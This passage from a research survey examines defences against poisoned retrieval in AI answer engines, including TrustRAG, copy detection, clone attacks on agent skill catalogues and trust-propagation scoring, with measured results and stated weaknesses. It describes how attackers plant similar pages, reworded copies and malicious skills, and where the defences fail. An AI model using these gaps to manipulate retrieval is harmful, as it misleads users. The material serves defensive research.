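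Estimates of the running time differ. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.16 to 3.65 times the time of ordinary retrieval, because each request is short. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, counted 11 model calls per question and about 12 times the time, probably because they ran the calls one after another. The method sometimes lowers accuracy too. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with nothing planted, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 48.0% of the Natural Questions set correctly with the keyword version and 58.6% without it.

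*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also starts from one answer per page, but uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and favours pages that the search engine ranked higher. Copies of a page never contradict each other, so enough of them could form the largest set.

### Treating close resemblance as suspicious

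Unlike GRADA, Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG treats a cluster of very similar pages as a sign of spam. Attackers often have a language model write several versions of one planted page, and these versions resemble each other more than honest pages do. TrustRAG's first stage sorts the retrieved pages into two groups by meaning and removes a group whose pages are suspiciously similar. A check for shared wording is meant to keep it from removing honest pages grouped with a single planted page.

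In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining pages, discards what conflicts, and chooses the more reliable source for its answer. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary retrieval. Zhou and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Natural Questions:

| Share of retrieved pages planted | False answers, no defence | False answers, RobustRAG | False answers, TrustRAG | Correct answers, TrustRAG |
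|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% | 82% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% | 83% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% | 84% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% | 85% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% | 83% |

The last row shows how much the second stage contributes. When every retrieved page is planted, the correct answers have to come from the model's memory, and Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any retrieval. Memory helps with old trivia but would not help with this month's best headphones, a little-known brand or a village that changed hands yesterday, which are the kinds of question the manipulators in the earlier cases chose. Without the second stage, one planted page in five still produced a false answer half the time, because a single page forms no cluster.

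Removing clusters of similar pages can also discard accurate reporting, because honest publishers reprint each other. For example, forty newspapers may carry the same agency report, and a rule against close resemblance could remove all of them. Keeping one copy from each cluster is safer than keeping all or none.

### Finding out which pages are copies

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 98%. Three copies of one report leave it at 80%, because the copies add no new evidence.

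Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They invented people, made up false claims about them, and asked four models whether each claim was true after showing them one report or three identical reports from different outlets. In a further condition, a note explained that the three were reprints of one agency story. The table shows how many of the 80 false claims each model accepted:

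| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim from a single report, so adding copies could barely increase its acceptance. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently acted on the note, and it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently and had no note. Larger models may do better still, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested discounted exact repeats. But a search engine can't write such a note without knowing which pages are copies.

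Finding copies is the easy part of the problem. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for copies by sampling runs of five words, essentially the method Fetterly and colleagues had used on web pages. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 shared an agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 27 were false matches caused by login pages and other standard text. Ignoring lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed nearly all the false matches.

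The method recognised 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened the way a newspaper would, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore compared the names in each report, because an independent reporter tends to mention people and places that the first report lacks, while a rewrite adds few. This separated reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but ordinary measures of word overlap did equally well. The name comparison also recognised only 17% of real articles that journalists had derived from the same source.

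They then tested the combined method on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, showing the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded copies and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

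Test results for such a defence can easily mislead, as an experiment with copied entries in a different kind of search shows. AI agents can look up "skills", packages of instructions for a particular task, in shared catalogues. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) added varied clones of a malicious skill to a catalogue of 177 legitimate ones and ran 440 searches. At least one clone reached the top five in 91.8% of searches, and the top five contained 2.8 clones on average. A defence that drops entries whose instructions are more than 85% alike reduced these figures to 26.6% and 0.27.

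The two figures after the defence are equal, so no list contained more than one clone, and merging worked as intended. But merging leaves one copy in place, so it can't explain why most lists contained none. The defence also rejected skills for containing certain strings, such as "http", that their descriptions didn't mention. These rules probably account for much of the improvement, but they also threw out 158 of the 177 honest skills, and the share of searches that returned the right honest skill fell to 6.1%.

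#### When nothing was copied

Metales and colleagues do not solve the case where several outlets agree to publish the same false claim and each writes its own article. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) explains why comparing texts cannot settle this in general. The same articles could come from three witnesses or from one person with three accounts, and a method that reads only the text cannot tell which.

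Chinese accounts that copy paid articles across platforms show that an attacker can also hold a majority of the retrieved pages. Tang and colleagues found that when Wenxin ranked road-bike brands, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the client's name or its invented hierarchy in their titles. Telling the paid articles among them from honest coverage takes evidence from outside the text, such as signs that the accounts are coordinated.

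### Trust scores for retrieved pages

TrustRank avoided counting pages altogether, because trust could come only from pages that a person had checked. Its closest successor for AI retrieval is TrustPropRAG, which Li and Chen (2026) describe in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It starts from a few documents that users have marked as reliable or unreliable, and connects all documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. It then chooses a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each document so that this total is as small as possible:

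total = sum over supporting or same-source pairs of w × (t1 − t2)² + sum over contradicting pairs of w × (t1 + t2 − 1)² + sum over checked documents of (t − label)²

The weight w reflects how certain the connection is. Suppose a user has marked page A as reliable, with a label of 1, page B contradicts A, and page C supports B. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B and C make every term zero, so C gets a trust score of 0 even though nobody has checked it. The engine then ranks pages by 0.6 times trust plus 0.4 times relevance to the question.

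Li and Chen tested this on three sets of 300 questions. For half the questions in each set, they added fluent documents that supported a wrong answer, and for 30% of all documents they supplied a label. The share of truthful documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. A separate comparison, averaged over two of the sets, shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Truthful documents in the top five | Correct answers |
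|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51% | 31% |
| Labels used only for the documents that have them | 62% | 36% |
| Labels spread through support and contradiction | 79% | 44% |
| The same, plus shared sources | 92% | 49% |

Spreading the labels clearly helps, but the last row is too favourable. These two sets don't record where a document came from, so Li and Chen simulated sources by putting truthful documents into some groups and false ones into others. As a result, no source published both, whereas a hacked newspaper site or a forum does. They also generated the labels from the known answers, though the method still beat ordinary retrieval when 40% of the labels were wrong.

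TrustRank had only 178 seeds, far short of labels for 30% of the documents. With so few labels, copies become a problem again, because TrustPropRAG gives documents with more support a higher starting score. If three planted copies support each other, and nobody has checked or contradicted them, their scores are already equal and lowering them would not improve the total. Li and Chen's analysis assumes that every connected group contains at least one checked document, which an attacker would try to prevent.

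Other researchers base trust on the publisher. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) has each source vote on the answer and weights the votes by the source's estimated reliability. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) grades everyone who passed a claim along, and raises confidence in the claim only when a second, independent chain of transmission supports it. Its experiments mainly show that this rule is triggered when chains are counted as independent, and leave open how to establish that chains on the web are independent.

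In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each page's relevance by a fixed score for its type of publisher, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for governments and 0.40 for user-generated content. In a collection of 120 health documents, ten of them planted, the share of relevant pages in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But over ten questions, the number of top-five places taken by planted pages fell only from 16 to 14 out of 50. A planted user post with a relevance of 0.9 still scores 0.36, as much as a government page with a relevance of 0.4.

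That test was easy because every planted page was labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. None of these studies scored real publishers on their past work and then measured the effect on a live answer engine. Anyone who bought an expired domain would also inherit its score by type, unless the engine noticed the change of owner.
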